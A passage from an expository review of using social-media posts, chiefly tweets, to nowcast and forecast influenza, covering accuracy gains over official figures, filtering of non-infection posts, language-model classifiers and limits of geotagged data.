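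When Paul and colleagues used the final official figures as inputs, tweets reduced the error by only 6.09%. Both versions of the test include the current week's tweets, so the difference comes from the quality of the official inputs. In the last two rows of the table, early figures plus tweets were about as accurate, on average, as final figures without tweets. Tweets therefore helped mostly by making up for errors in the early official figures, and added much less information beyond what accurate figures for past weeks would have provided. A health department whose first reports are nearly complete can expect a gain closer to 6% than to 30%.

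The advantage lasted when the models looked further ahead.

| Weeks ahead | Error, official figures only | Error with tweets | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 24.5% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 20.7% |
| 8 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 17.9% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 20.2% |

Over most of this range, adding tweets allowed forecasts one to two weeks further ahead with about the same accuracy. For example, a forecast with tweets for six weeks ahead was about as accurate as one without them for four weeks ahead. The long-range results are less reliable, because at eight weeks the baseline was no better than the average of earlier years and its error varied widely between seasons. The three seasons also provide only three epidemics, and the models tested on 2011–12 were trained on the two seasons that followed, data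 a real forecaster would not have had.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from Google searches, did badly in the same test. Adding its estimates to the baseline raised the error from 0.30 to 0.45 points in 2012–13, when they greatly overestimated the peak. Adding them made no difference in 2011–12 and helped slightly in 2013–14.

### Tweets beside searches and clinic records

A year later, Santillana, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) ran a stricter test in *Combining Search, Social Media, and Traditional Data Sources to Improve Influenza Surveillance*. They fitted the same two equations to the first two seasons and tested them on later weeks, up to February 2015. They used early official figures as inputs and revised ones to judge the results. They then compared tweets with four other sources and combined all five. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, which give extra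 weight to large errors.

| Nowcast | Error, percentage points | Weeks with the right direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from official figures | 0.501 | 68.2% |
| Baseline plus tweets | 0.415 | 62.4% |
| Flu Near You, a weekly symptom survey of volunteers | 0.385 | 65.9% |
| Records from medical practices managed by athenahealth | 0.351 | 77.7% |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.333 | 75.3% |
| Google searches for 100 terms | 0.245 | 65.9% |
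| Best combination of all five sources | 0.176 | 69.4% |

Adding tweets to the baseline reduced its error by 17% on later data, a smaller gain than on the earlier data. But the model with tweets was wrong more often than the baseline about whether flu was rising or falling, and its largest error was slightly greater. Every other source gave a smaller error than tweets did.

The combination was far better than any single source. It also stayed accurate when individual sources failed. In 2014–15, the athenahealth estimate overshot the peak by more than 30% and Google Flu Trends by about 15%, but the combined estimate got the peak right. Santillana and colleagues attribute part of this success to social media, but they did not repeat the test without tweets. Searches alone had an error of 0.245, so the combination might have done nearly as well without tweets.

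Officials can also wait a few days for the first official figure. Santillana and colleagues put its error at 0.162 points, slightly below the 0.176 of their best combination. In Paul and colleagues' data, the first figure was off by 0.137 points on average and the nowcast with tweets by 0.19. In both cases, the nowcast was available several days earlier but was somewhat less accurate. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, however, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected Google's estimates with recent official figures, and over five seasons the corrected estimates were closer to the final rate than the first official figures were.

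### Forecasts for military populations

National figures are easier to predict than local ones. In *Forecasting influenza-like illness dynamics for military populations using neural networks*, Volkova, Ayton and colleagues (2017) tested how well tweets predicted the share of visits to military clinics and hospitals that were for flu-like illness, defined broadly to include colds, bronchitis and ear infections. The study covered 31 military locations, 25 of them in the United States. The patients were service members, retired personnel and their families. The 171 million geotagged tweets, posted from 2011 to 2014, came from anyone within 25 miles of a location, so many of the people posting had no connection to the clinics.

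Volkova and colleagues did not sort out the infection posts. They gave the models weekly frequencies of thousands of words and let the models find the useful ones. In a trial at six locations, using 4 million tweets from people whose profiles mentioned the military, they compared several kinds of input:

- single words and short phrases;
- hashtags and mentions of other users;
- topics, meaning groups of words that tend to occur together;
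- clusters of words with similar uses;
- 14 measures of style, such as tweet length and the use of capitals.

Single words, word clusters, and hashtags and mentions worked best, while topics and style worked worst, but the order depended heavily on the model. For the current week, support vector regression reached a correlation of 0.64 using word clusters and 0.19 using word pairs. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a series step by step and carries information forward, reached 0.22 using clusters and 0.79 using word pairs. The third model, AdaBoost, which builds a series of simple models that each give more weight to the cases the previous ones got wrong, reached 0.60 using clusters and 0.47 using word pairs.

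In their main test, Volkova and colleagues gave an LSTM past clinic data, tweets, or both. They trained it on two years of data and tested it on the following year, 2014. The table gives the correlation and then the typical percentage error, each averaged over the 31 locations.

| Inputs | This week | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic data | 0.84; 44.1% | 0.71; 53.6% | 0.53; 61.8% |
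| Tweets | 0.80; 62.4% | 0.76; 69.6% | 0.74; 76.6% |
| Both | 0.90; 41.5% | 0.82; 52.7% | 0.74; 57.6% |

Judged by correlation, adding tweets improved the forecasts a great deal, especially two weeks ahead. But it lowered the percentage errors by less than a tenth at every range, and tweets alone always gave larger errors than clinic data alone. The tweets seem to have helped the model follow the shape of the season more than its level, and a clinic needs the level to decide how many staff to call in. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between places, with generally worse results where there were few tweets.

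Two choices make the result harder to interpret. In the six-location trial, support vector regression was the best model for clinic data, with a typical error of 10% against 15% for the LSTM. The main test therefore compared tweets with a baseline that was probably not the strongest available. The estimates for the current week also used only data from earlier weeks, which removed the main advantage of tweets, that they are already available for the current week.

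### The most that a nowcast can add

The baselines so far were simple, so they were easy to improve on. Osthus and colleagues started with a much stronger model that combines the mechanics of disease transmission with a statistical description of past seasons. It uses only ILINet figures, yet in their comparison its national forecasts beat every entry in CDC's 2015–16 and 2016–17 forecasting challenges.

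They ran three versions of the model for the whole country and ten regions, over 25 weeks in each of five seasons. The first had no data for the most recent week, which CDC had yet to publish. The second filled the gap with a nowcast from Google searches. The third used the final official figure, which no forecaster could have had at the time, to show the most that any nowcast, including one based on posts, could improve this model's forecasts.

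The score is roughly the average probability that forecasts gave to the correct outcome or one close to it. It was 0.368 without a nowcast, 0.402 with searches and 0.442 with the perfect nowcast. The improvement from searches was less than half the improvement from the perfect nowcast, but it was still useful, since about the same difference in score separated first place from seventh in the 2016–17 challenge.

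Most of the gain was in forecasts for the next few weeks. Even a perfect nowcast barely improved forecasts of when the season would start, when it would peak or how high the peak would be, because this week's level is a weak predictor of a peak that may be two months away. The search nowcasts made short-term forecasts worse in December and early January, when flu tends to rise fastest and accuracy mattered most, even though their correlation with the official figures over a whole season averaged 0.885. Posts might do better or worse than searches in those weeks, but Osthus and colleagues did not test them.

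### Forecasting competitions

Contestants in a forecasting competition must submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answer, which removes one weakness of all these studies. CDC held its first such competition for the 2013–14 season. Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues (2016), in *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention’s predict the 2013–2014*, report on the nine teams that completed it and their 13 sets of forecasts. Every team had to use digital data, and six used Twitter.

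The season peaked in late December at 4.6% of visits. Of the 13 forecasts due on 2 December, only one came within a week of the peak, and the median forecast put it about a month too late. By 30 January, a month after the peak, 11 of the 13 forecasts had it right.

The contest can't show whether posts helped, because every team had to use digital data and the teams differed in their models as well as their sources. Biggerstaff and colleagues warn against using the results to recommend a method. The next year's challenge was more useful for this comparison, since four models used internet data and three did not. Osthus and colleagues note that the two best performers were among the three that did not use it. Seven models in one season are little evidence, but internet data was clearly not necessary for a good forecast.

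The challenge, now called FluSight, changed its target in 2021–22 from flu-like illness to hospital admissions with confirmed influenza. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. They also found that most revisions to the admissions data were small, with 94% of updates to state figures in the first season and 83% in the second changing the count by fewer than ten admissions. If tweets were useful in 2014 mainly because early ILINet figures were wrong, there is less for them to correct in data with smaller revisions.

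### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The tests described above that compare tweets against a baseline all use data from before March 2015. Newer studies that add outside data to forecasting models mostly use search data. In *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data*, Dang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested several deep-learning models on flu-like illness in Hubei, China. They added data on Baidu searches, travel, weather, air quality and the strictness of COVID-19 rules. They used no posts, though they mention social media as a source that others are exploring.

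Their results also show that more data does not always help. One model that combines two types of neural network had an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.76 with past illness figures alone, 0.81 with searches added, and 0.62 with weather and travel data added as well. Shen, Xiong and Sun (2026), in *Fusing meteorological factors and baidu search index with an adapted deformtime model*, likewise used search and weather data for Beijing. A model for Greece by Athanasiou and colleagues, which *A Deep Learning Framework for Using Search Engine Data* cites as earlier work, is an exception because it included Twitter data.

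The leading US flu forecasts that describe their inputs rely on official data. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University runs the only model that beat FluSight's combined forecast in both seasons that Mathis and colleagues evaluated. According to Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation*, the group tried adding emergency-department visits, Google searches for symptoms and wastewater data for 2024–25, and emergency visits improved the score most. The resulting model predicts hospital admissions from the previous two weeks' admissions and emergency visits. It has nearly the same form as the 2014 equation but uses emergency visits instead of tweets.

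Other recent work follows the same pattern. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) tests large general-purpose forecasting models on past hospital admissions and flu-like illness. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* supplements the newer hospital admissions data, which have a short history, with data from an older hospital surveillance network.

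In *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025) used counts of Facebook friendships between states, rather than counts of posts, to estimate how infection might spread from one state to another. In a test on past data from the Omicron surge, their four-week forecasts were closer to the truth than the combined forecast of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub by an average of 69 hospitalizations per state.

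Wang and colleagues cite the 30% improvement from tweets but not the 6% figure, and explain why they consider posts impractical. Forecasters had only one day between the release of new data and the Hub's deadline. A system based on posts also needs continuous access to a platform and can break when the platform changes its rules. A program can classify posts as they arrive, so the deadline alone is not a strong objection. Losing access in the middle of a season would be more serious, because a model fitted with a post count can't run without one.

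CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups in November. CDC names the contributing models but doesn't list their data sources, so we can't rule out that some use posts. Hospital reporting is also still late. In CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), 26 states had complete data from fewer than 80% of their hospitals for the latest week. Tweets helped most with gaps like these in 2014, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether posts could fill them now.

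## Why many disease posts do not report an infection

Most of the studies so far start from posts containing a word such as "flu", and many of those posts come from people who are well. An and Weber (2015), in *Whom Should We Sense in "Social Sensing"*, collected tweets containing "flu" from January to November 2014, removed retweets and likely spam, and asked online workers to read a sample of 1,000. About 4% had nothing to do with influenza. Of the rest, only 45% reported that the person tweeting or someone they knew had flu.

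Real reports are even rarer among all tweets. According to *Automatic detection of tweets reporting cases of influenza like illnesses in Australia*, about 0.1–0.2% of 13.5 million tweets from the state of Victoria in the 2011 flu season reported a case. A keyword search kept 0.75% of the tweets, so even if it found every real report, at least 73% of the tweets it kept did not report a case.

Posts that mention a disease without reporting an infection do little harm if their share of the total stays constant. Suppose 1,000 posts mention flu in an ordinary week, of which 500 are infection posts and 500 are awareness posts. If that split never changed, the count would still rise and fall with illness, and the slope of the fitted line would correct for the extra posts. But if a news story added 2,500 awareness posts in a week when no more people were ill, the keyword count would rise 3.5-fold,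 from 1,000 to 3,500. A filter that keeps 87% of infection posts and 10% of awareness posts would reduce the false rise to about half, from 485 posts to 735.

### Worry, jokes and past illnesses

Many awareness posts use the same words as infection posts. Broniatowski and colleagues mention people who hope not to catch flu and people who write about a celebrity's flu. Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text*, add past illnesses, such as a fever last month, and hypothetical ones, such as the flu someone might catch by going out.

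Figures of speech differ by language and disease. Chen and colleagues had to exclude Weibo posts saying that someone was so handsome it gave the writer a fever. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* (Deiner, Deiner and colleagues, 2025), a study of conjunctivitis, or pink eye, includes rules for handling mentions of dreams, films and cannabis slang, since smoking cannabis also reddens the eyes.

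### Reposts, links and automated accounts

A retweet repeats someone else's words, so it rarely means that another person is ill. In *The Reliability of Tweets as a Supplementary Method of Seasonal Influenza Surveillance*, Aslam, Tsou and colleagues (2014) collected 159,802 tweets containing "flu" from within 17 miles of the centres of 11 US cities during the 2013–14 season. In Chicago, weekly counts of original tweets correlated at 0.50 with the rate of flu-like illness at clinics, compared with 0.04 for retweets. In Detroit, the figures were 0.84 and 0.44. In Boston and Denver, however, the correlation was higher for retweets.

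These gaps are much larger than the one Li and Cardie found nationally, where removing retweets and repeat posts barely changed the correlation. One popular post can probably distort a city's weekly count more easily than a country's.

Links were a less reliable sign of noise. Tweets without a link did better in six of ten cities and worse in the other four. Aslam and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out tweets from people who were likely to be ill, which improved the correlation in five of the ten. In San Diego, where they had laboratory-confirmed cases, dropping retweets worked almost as well as using the classifier. The correlation there was 0.40 for retweets, 0.92 for original tweets and 0.93 for tweets the classifier accepted.

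Organizations and automated accounts post about flu too. An and Weber had online workers look up 9,961 accounts that had tweeted about it. About 72% belonged to individuals and 6% to organizations. The other 22% no longer existed, often because Twitter had suspended them. Nowcasts were less accurate when they used groups of users with more organizations. An and Weber also counted each user only once a week, which limits the effect of an account that posts hundreds of times.

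Chen and colleagues removed 52,339 posts by institutions or bots, 13% of those they collected, and another 67,234 duplicates. Neither their study nor An and Weber's shows how much of the noise was automated, because Chen and colleagues counted bots together with institutions and An and Weber could not tell why each account was missing.

### Three filters in the 2012–13 season

Before the 2012–13 flu season began, Broniatowski and colleagues built a system to separate infection posts from awareness posts, and they ran it from 30 September 2012 to 31 May 2013. The system collected tweets that matched any of 269 health-related keywords and passed them through three filters. They trained the first filter on 5,128 hand-labelled tweets and the other two on 11,990 tweets from earlier flu seasons.

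In the table, precision is the share of accepted tweets that the filter was right to accept. Recall is the share of tweets the filter should have accepted that it did accept.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet about health? | 90% | 32% |
| Is it about influenza? | 67% | 87% |
| Does it report an infection? | 74% | 87% |

Errors add up when a tweet has to pass all three filters. If the filters made their mistakes independently, only about half of the tweets that passed the last two would be real infection reports, and the system would find about a quarter of all such reports. The researchers accepted the first filter's low recall because they had plenty of tweets. The tweets that passed by mistake would matter less if their share stayed about the same from week to week.

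The system found 570,000 infection tweets worldwide. A location program called Carmen placed 104,200 of them in the United States and 4,800 in New York City. Broniatowski and colleagues divided each weekly count by the number of tweets in a random sample and compared the result with a count of tweets containing the US Department of Health and Human Services' flu keywords.

| Test | Infection tweets | Keyword tweets |
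|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ILINet | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Weeks with the right direction of change | 85% | 46% |
| Correlation with New York emergency visits for flu-like illness | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with ILINet after differencing twice | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The filters also reduced the average error by 55%, going by the study's own error figures, although the text puts the reduction at 45%.

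The keyword count produced several false peaks. It jumped after a CDC press briefing on flu on 3 December 2012, around New Year when many news outlets reported on the epidemic, and after CDC's 5 April 2013 press conference on H7N9 bird flu in China. The infection count rose only slightly or not at all at these times.

The New York result is the strongest evidence in the table, because the city's health department ran the comparison itself as a blind test. The result for the direction of change in flu activity is weaker, because it covers only the 13 weeks in which activity changed more than usual. The count of posts reporting an infection got the direction right in 11 of those weeks, and the keyword count did so in 6. The national correlation of 0.93 comes from only one season, which had a strong peak, and the same classifier matched US figures less closely in the longer ten-place comparison.

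### Removing the seasonal trend

Broniatowski and colleagues used differencing to check that the match was more than two winter peaks coinciding, as in the hot chocolate example. Differencing replaces each week's value with its change from the week before, so 2, 4, 6 and 7 become 2, 2 and 1, and a second round gives 0 and −1. This removes most of a smooth seasonal rise and fall but keeps sudden changes. They differenced twice because each week's CDC value still depended on the previous one after the first round.

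After both rounds, infection tweets had a correlation of 0.82 with ILINet. Tweets therefore followed the season's irregular movements as well as its overall shape, unlike the hot chocolate posts. But keyword tweets reached 0.78, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 35 weeks of data, the test could easily have missed a real advantage, so it is unclear how much the filters helped with these short-term movements.

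The researchers also checked whether tweet counts changed before the official figures did, and found that the two rose and fell in the same weeks, both nationally and in New York.

### Ebola posts in the United States

Fears about Ebola in 2014 produced a huge number of posts, almost none of which reported an infection. Laboratories had confirmed four cases in the United States by the end of October. *Vaccination hesitancy* reports that 10.5 million tweets mentioned Ebola between 16 September and 6 October. *Fear on the networks* describes a collection of 6.4 million tweets from March to November, most of which were retweets of news agencies and official health organizations.

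Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, studied the six weeks to 31 October 2014. From a sample of up to 1% of all tweets, they kept US tweets that mentioned Ebola, then removed retweets and tweets from news organizations. That left 250,723 tweets from 118,705 users, virtually none of whom could have had Ebola. Americans also searched Google about 26 million times for "Ebola" and 22,200 times for "Do I have Ebola". The second search sounds like one a patient would make, but there were more than 5,000 such searches for every real US case.

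Towers and colleagues then tested whether television news could explain the daily numbers. They counted the Ebola videos that Fox News and MSNBC published each day and used a model borrowed from epidemics:

new tweets per day = βVS/N

V is the number of videos that day, S is the number of people still likely to tweet about Ebola, N is the US population, and β measures how strongly a video prompts people to tweet. Everyone who tweets leaves S, so the same amount of coverage produces fewer tweets as people lose interest.

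The model accounted for 75% of the daily variation in tweets containing "Ebola", and for 65–76% across all the tweet and search series. Fitted to the first three weeks, it explained 63% of the variation in those tweets over the next three weeks, while a straight-line relation with the number of videos explained 44%. Early on, each video prompted about 180 tweets in the sample, or about 18,000 on the whole platform if the sample held 1% of all tweets.

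News coverage may not have caused all of this, because a newly confirmed case could prompt broadcasters and the public to react on the same day. But the timing offers some support for an effect of the news. The number of videos helped predict the next day's volume for three of the five series, though not for tweets containing "Ebola" alone, and none of the series helped predict the number of videos. The loss of interest also makes it hard to correct for news, because a fixed deduction for each story would remove too little at the start of an outbreak and too much later.

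Attention was also highest in places with few cases. *Assessing Ebola-related web search behaviour* found that worldwide searches for "Ebola" were 76 times higher in October 2014 than in March, when the first reports of the outbreak appeared. Searches peaked with news of the first US case, although nearly all the patients were in West Africa.

Published studies may make disease tracking look easier than it is. Towers and colleagues warn that researchers seldom publish results that show no correlation, and three of the team had trouble predicting outbreaks from Twitter in work they never published.

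### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends had the same problem with searches. Google launched it in 2008, after testing 50 million common search queries against past flu figures and keeping the 45 that together matched those figures best. The system missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, overestimated flu through much of 2011–2013, and at one point in the 2012–13 season estimated twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC recorded.

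Heavy news coverage is one likely cause. Towers and colleagues mention New York state's declaration of a public-health emergency that winter, which may have led healthy people to search for flu. That same season, the infection filters kept most of the false peaks out of the tweet counts. Searches are harder to filter than posts because a healthy person and a patient may both type "flu symptoms", while a post often makes clear who is ill.

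Besides news coverage, other problems were that the chosen queries covered several different health conditions and that Google kept changing how its search engine worked. Google began to adjust the estimates for news coverage in autumn 2013 and stopped publishing them in August 2015. From March 2007 to August 2015, the estimates' average error was 0.38 percentage points. Repeating the latest official figure would have given an average error of 0.20 percentage points.

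### Checks against medical records

Bodnar, Barclay and colleagues (2014), in *On the Ground Validation of Online Diagnosis with Twitter and Medical Records*, checked individual users instead of totals. The health service at Pennsylvania State University gave them details of 104 people professionally diagnosed with influenza in the 2012–13 season and 122 people without that diagnosis. Most were students. Some had no Twitter account that the researchers could read. Of the 104 flu patients, 35 had tweeted in the month of their diagnosis.

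The researchers read all 1,609 tweets that these 35 people wrote that month and found 58 about being ill, written by 17 of them (49%). The other 18 patients tweeted that month without mentioning their illness, so no filter could have found them from what they wrote. Because the group was so small, the true share could be from about a third to two-thirds.

Bodnar and colleagues also read 1,609 tweets from times when users did not have influenza, and none reported having it. Their summary by user shows no false reports from 66 people without flu, but 66 people are too few to rule out a false-report rate as high as 4%. Even a rate of 1% matters when most people are healthy. If 10 of every 1,000 users have flu and half of them post about it, there are 5 true reports. If 1% of the other 990 wrongly post that they have flu, they add about 10 false ones.

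Some words were much stronger signs of a diagnosis than others. The odds that "flu" appeared were 40 times higher in a month with a diagnosis than in other months. The odds were 26 times higher for "fever" and 5 times higher for "sick". For "cold", which can also refer to the weather, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

People may also tweet more or less than usual when they are ill. A rule that flagged any month with an unusual number of tweets caught 14 of 39 months with flu, but also flagged 27 of 219 months without it.

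Bodnar and colleagues combined these clues with the tweets of each user's contacts and report more than 99% accuracy at identifying who had flu, including people who never mentioned it. That figure is probably too high, because they picked the best of several classifiers using the same small group of people, and the word stems that pointed most strongly to flu included "salt", "riot" and "meal". Choosing keywords because they fit carries the same risk. The 17 out of 35 is more reliable because it comes from reading what patients wrote.

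### People who are wrong about having flu

Someone can honestly report having flu and be wrong. Mowery (2016), in *Twitter Influenza Surveillance*, looked for such mistakes in the US season of 2011–12, when positive laboratory tests peaked about three months later than in the next two seasons. Mowery took a 10% sample of tweets, removed retweets and tweets with links, and used a classifier with 86% precision to find people who reported being ill. The number of these people who mentioned "flu" still rose in late 2011 and was highest around December, as if the season had come at its usual time.

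Mowery estimated the number of mistaken posts in four steps:

- The level of flu tweets in the middle of each year served as the background level.
- Anything above that level between August and December 2011 counted as misdiagnosis, since laboratories were finding little influenza.
- For early 2012, the excess shrank steadily until it reached the background level in June.
- The next two seasons received the same pattern, scaled to their own background levels.

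This gave 47,907 mistaken tweets out of 121,234, or about 40%. The figure is rough because two of the three seasons rely on a pattern from the first. It may also be too high, since subtracting these tweets made the next two seasons appear to start late. Some of the excess could also be awareness posts that the classifier failed to filter out, for example during autumn vaccination campaigns.

Correcting for the mistakes was difficult. Mowery estimated the mistakes in each season from the other two seasons, which raised the correlation with laboratory results from 0.72 to 0.76 and removed the false autumn rises in 2012 and 2013. But the corrected tweet data still gave the wrong timing for the 2011–12 season, which was unusual, and health officials most need a warning in unusual seasons.

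A Twitter model for England made a similar error in 2015–16. *The added value of online user-generated content in traditional methods* reports that the model showed a peak in week 47, in November, although the official season did not start until January. Mistaken self-diagnosis or news coverage could explain that peak.

How much these mistakes matter depends on which official series the posts are compared with. Mowery used positive influenza tests. ILINet counts flu-like illness whatever virus causes it, so a person who blames flu for another infection may still belong in its figures. In Paul and colleagues' test, infection tweets matched ILINet's 2011–12 figures much better than a forecast based on the calendar did.

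Symptoms alone are a poor guide to influenza. *Decreased Seasonal Influenza Rates Detected in a Crowdsourced Influenza-Like Illness Surveillance System* reports on Flu Near You, the weekly survey of volunteers. In February 2020, volunteers filed 1,321 reports of flu-like illness, and only 109 (8%) included confirmed influenza. Many of the others may never have been tested, but even among volunteers who were, only 12% had influenza. Rapid tests also miss many influenza cases; *Factors associated with seasonal influenza self-diagnosis* cites a combined analysis in which they detected only 62%.

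### How well language models sort posts

Large language models can follow written rules about what counts as an infection post, so researchers no longer need thousands of hand-labelled examples. Chen and colleagues prompted DeepSeek to look for evidence of flu-like illness and then check five exclusions: illness in someone outside the author's immediate family, illness at another time, a figure of speech, a clearly different disease, and a post only about vaccines, medicine supplies, news or worry. Its labels matched the agreed judgement of two human readers on 91.5% of 200 posts. The researchers had adjusted their instructions using the same 200 posts, so accuracy on new posts is probably lower.

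Classifying posts more accurately did not clearly improve the final estimate. The smaller model trained on DeepSeek's labels matched official figures for flu-like illness only slightly more closely than keyword counts did. An older type of classifier, which weighted words and word pairs, learned from the same labels but did far worse than either, with a correlation of 0.185.

Van Supranes and colleagues show why a good test score can be misleading. They trained a language model in the usual way to recognize eight symptoms and illnesses in short messages similar to tweets, then tested it on pairs of messages that differed in one detail, such as whether a fever began this morning or last week. The model scored only if it got both messages right. They also tried training with similar contrasting examples, and gave GPT-4.1 written instructions without further training.

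F1 in the table combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each model detected flu or fever in 200 posts from other collections.

| Method | Standard test, F1 | Both messages right | Other posts, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 0.87 | 34% | 0.80 |
| Training with contrasting examples | 0.88 | 83% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 with instructions | 0.78 | 92% | 0.91 |

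GPT-4.1 scored lowest on the standard test but best on both other tasks. Across the methods the researchers tried, the standard test score had almost no correlation with performance on other posts (rank correlation −0.04), while the score on contrasting pairs had a rank correlation of 0.81. Earlier filters were also tested on posts similar to those they had learned from, so their precision and recall may have been lower in a new season.

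These results are limited because the researchers edited some of the 200 posts to make the symptoms or their timing clearer, and because GPT-5 wrote the contrasting pairs, which might have favoured GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. Still, language models now seem able to recognise most of the kinds of post that keyword counts wrongly included, such as those about past illness, recovery or speculation. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web service that applies them to COVID-19, using tweets in which people report their own infections.

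Working out the cause of an illness is much harder. Deiner and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two eye specialists on 90 posts about conjunctivitis. Averaged across possible causes, GPT-4 found 63% of the causes the specialists had identified in artificial posts, 47% in posts from online forums and 10% in the 26 posts from Twitter. The study used an early version of GPT-4, but a more capable model would probably struggle too, because a short post often contains nothing that distinguishes a viral infection from a bacterial one. The specialists often disagreed about whether a case was infectious.

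Language models can also add error if the model changes. Chen and colleagues reached DeepSeek through an online service under the name "deepseek-chat", which now leads to a different model, so nobody can repeat their labelling with the original one. If a surveillance system's model changed mid-season, the count could rise or fall without any change in illness. Chen and colleagues' smaller model avoids this problem because they can keep using the same copy.

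### What better reading cannot remove

Even someone who interpreted every post correctly would miss ill people who don't post about their illness. *Estimating the secondary attack rate and serial interval of influenza-like illnesses* describes a survey of Twitter users in which 83% of those who tweeted about their family said they would tweet about a relative's flu. Among the Pennsylvania patients who tweeted in the month of their diagnosis, 49% mentioned being ill. The two figures describe different situations, but what people say they would post may not reliably predict what they do post.

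Ill users who don't post distort the estimate mainly when their share changes, because the fitted line would adjust for a constant share. Suppose 1,000 users are ill at the start of an epidemic and half of them post about it, giving 500 infection posts. A month later, 1,500 are ill, but the novelty has worn off and only 30% post, giving 450. Cases have risen by half while posts have fallen by a tenth, even though every post is true and the filter has classified each one correctly. Something similar may have happened in May 2009, when the share of tweets about swine flu fell as cases rose, although those tweets also included awareness posts.

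Changes in who uses a platform can have the same effect. In An and Weber's data, the classifier labeled about 55% of women's flu tweets as reports of illness, compared with 43% of men's, among users whose first names suggested their gender. If the proportion of women changed, the same number of flu tweets would represent a different number of infections. They note that an earlier study found that most Twitter users were men, but that this may have changed by 2015. Such changes are hard to track on X now that researchers have lost much of their access to its data.

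Refitting the model to recent official figures can correct for slow changes like these, but it can't correct for a sudden change until the official figures arrive, and the nowcast is meant to estimate those figures before then. Surveys such as Flu Near You avoid part of the problem by asking volunteers every week whether they are ill, so they also collect reports from people who are well. But they are far smaller than Twitter. Bodnar and colleagues note that 9,456 people reported to Flu Near You in the last week of December 2013, and that in a similar Dutch survey only 53% of participants took part for five weeks or more.

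## How many posts and users can be placed on a map

A post about an infection counts towards a city's estimate only if researchers can tell that it came from that city. At the rate Culotta found, 100,000 posts a week from one city would include about 70 that mention flu. Researchers often cite a figure of 0.85% for the share of posts that carry a geotag, and at that rate fewer than one of those 70 would show where it came from. The located share, the fraction of posts that researchers can assign to an area by any method, therefore limits what they can estimate for a small place.

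### Settings, users and posts

Published figures for how much of Twitter has a location range from under 1% to over 40%, mainly because they measure different things. Sloan and Morgan (2015), in *Who Tweets with Their Location?*, used a 1% sample of tweets from April 2015 and give three separate percentages:

- 41.6% of 30.0 million users had the location services setting on.
- 3.1% of 23.8 million users had at least one geotagged tweet in the sample.
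- About 0.85% of tweets had a geotag, according to earlier research that they cite.

The second group of users is smaller because it leaves out 6.2 million who appeared in the sample only through retweets, which cannot carry a geotag.

The 41.6% figure greatly overstates the usable data, because most people who had turned the setting on still left the location off their tweets. A researcher who took it as the share of posts with a location would expect 416 such posts in every 1,000, but at the actual rate of 0.85% there would be eight or nine.

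The percentage of users found to geotag depends on how many of each user's tweets the researcher sees. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, Huang and Carley (2019) downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each of 20 million users and found that almost a quarter had geotagged at least once. The table compares their figures with those from the 2015 sample and from a 2011 sample in *"Right Time, Right Place" Health Communication on Twitter* (Burton, Tanner and colleagues, 2012).

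| Study | Tweets seen per user | Users with a geotag | Tweets with a geotag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton and colleagues | 2.5 on average | 2.70% | 2.02% |
| Sloan and Morgan | Those in a 1% sample for one month | 3.1% | Not measured |
| Huang and Carley | 2,065 on average | 24.38% | 2.31% |

Someone who geotags one tweet in 50 has a 4% chance of being counted as a geotagger if the researcher sees two of their tweets, and an 87% chance if the researcher sees 100. The rise from 3.1% to 24.38% is therefore not evidence that geotagging became more popular.

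Geotags also come from a minority of users. In Huang and Carley's collection, three-quarters of users had no geotagged tweets, and the rest averaged about 196 each. If everyone had geotagged 2.31% of their tweets at random, nearly every user would have had at least one. In *Identifying Data Noises, User Biases, and System Errors in Geo-tagged Twitter Messages*, Tsou (2017) found that 1% of active users wrote 16% of geotagged tweets.

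Many people who geotag their tweets do so only some of the time. Tasse, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *State of the Geotags*, examined 3,406 users who had geotagged at least once in the Pittsburgh area. Twitter's app kept geotagging on or off until the user changed it, and about 60% of these users changed it at least once per 100 tweets. The researchers also surveyed frequent geotaggers. Of the 78 who replied, 17 described geotagging at an event and 9 while travelling. Only about 2% of those invited took part, but the answers suggest that geotags may be more common when people are out than when they are ill at home.

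### What profile locations add

Burton and colleagues collected 23.8 million tweets from 9.5 million users over two weeks in October and November 2011. They then checked how many more users they could place by using a program to search profiles for text followed by a comma and the name or abbreviation of a US state, as in "Denver, CO". The table shows the results for 2.1 million users whose time zone Twitter labelled as US and Canada.

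| Source of location | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Exact coordinates | 1.96% |
| Place tag | 2.88% |
| State named in profile | 14.92% |
| Any of these | 17.13% |

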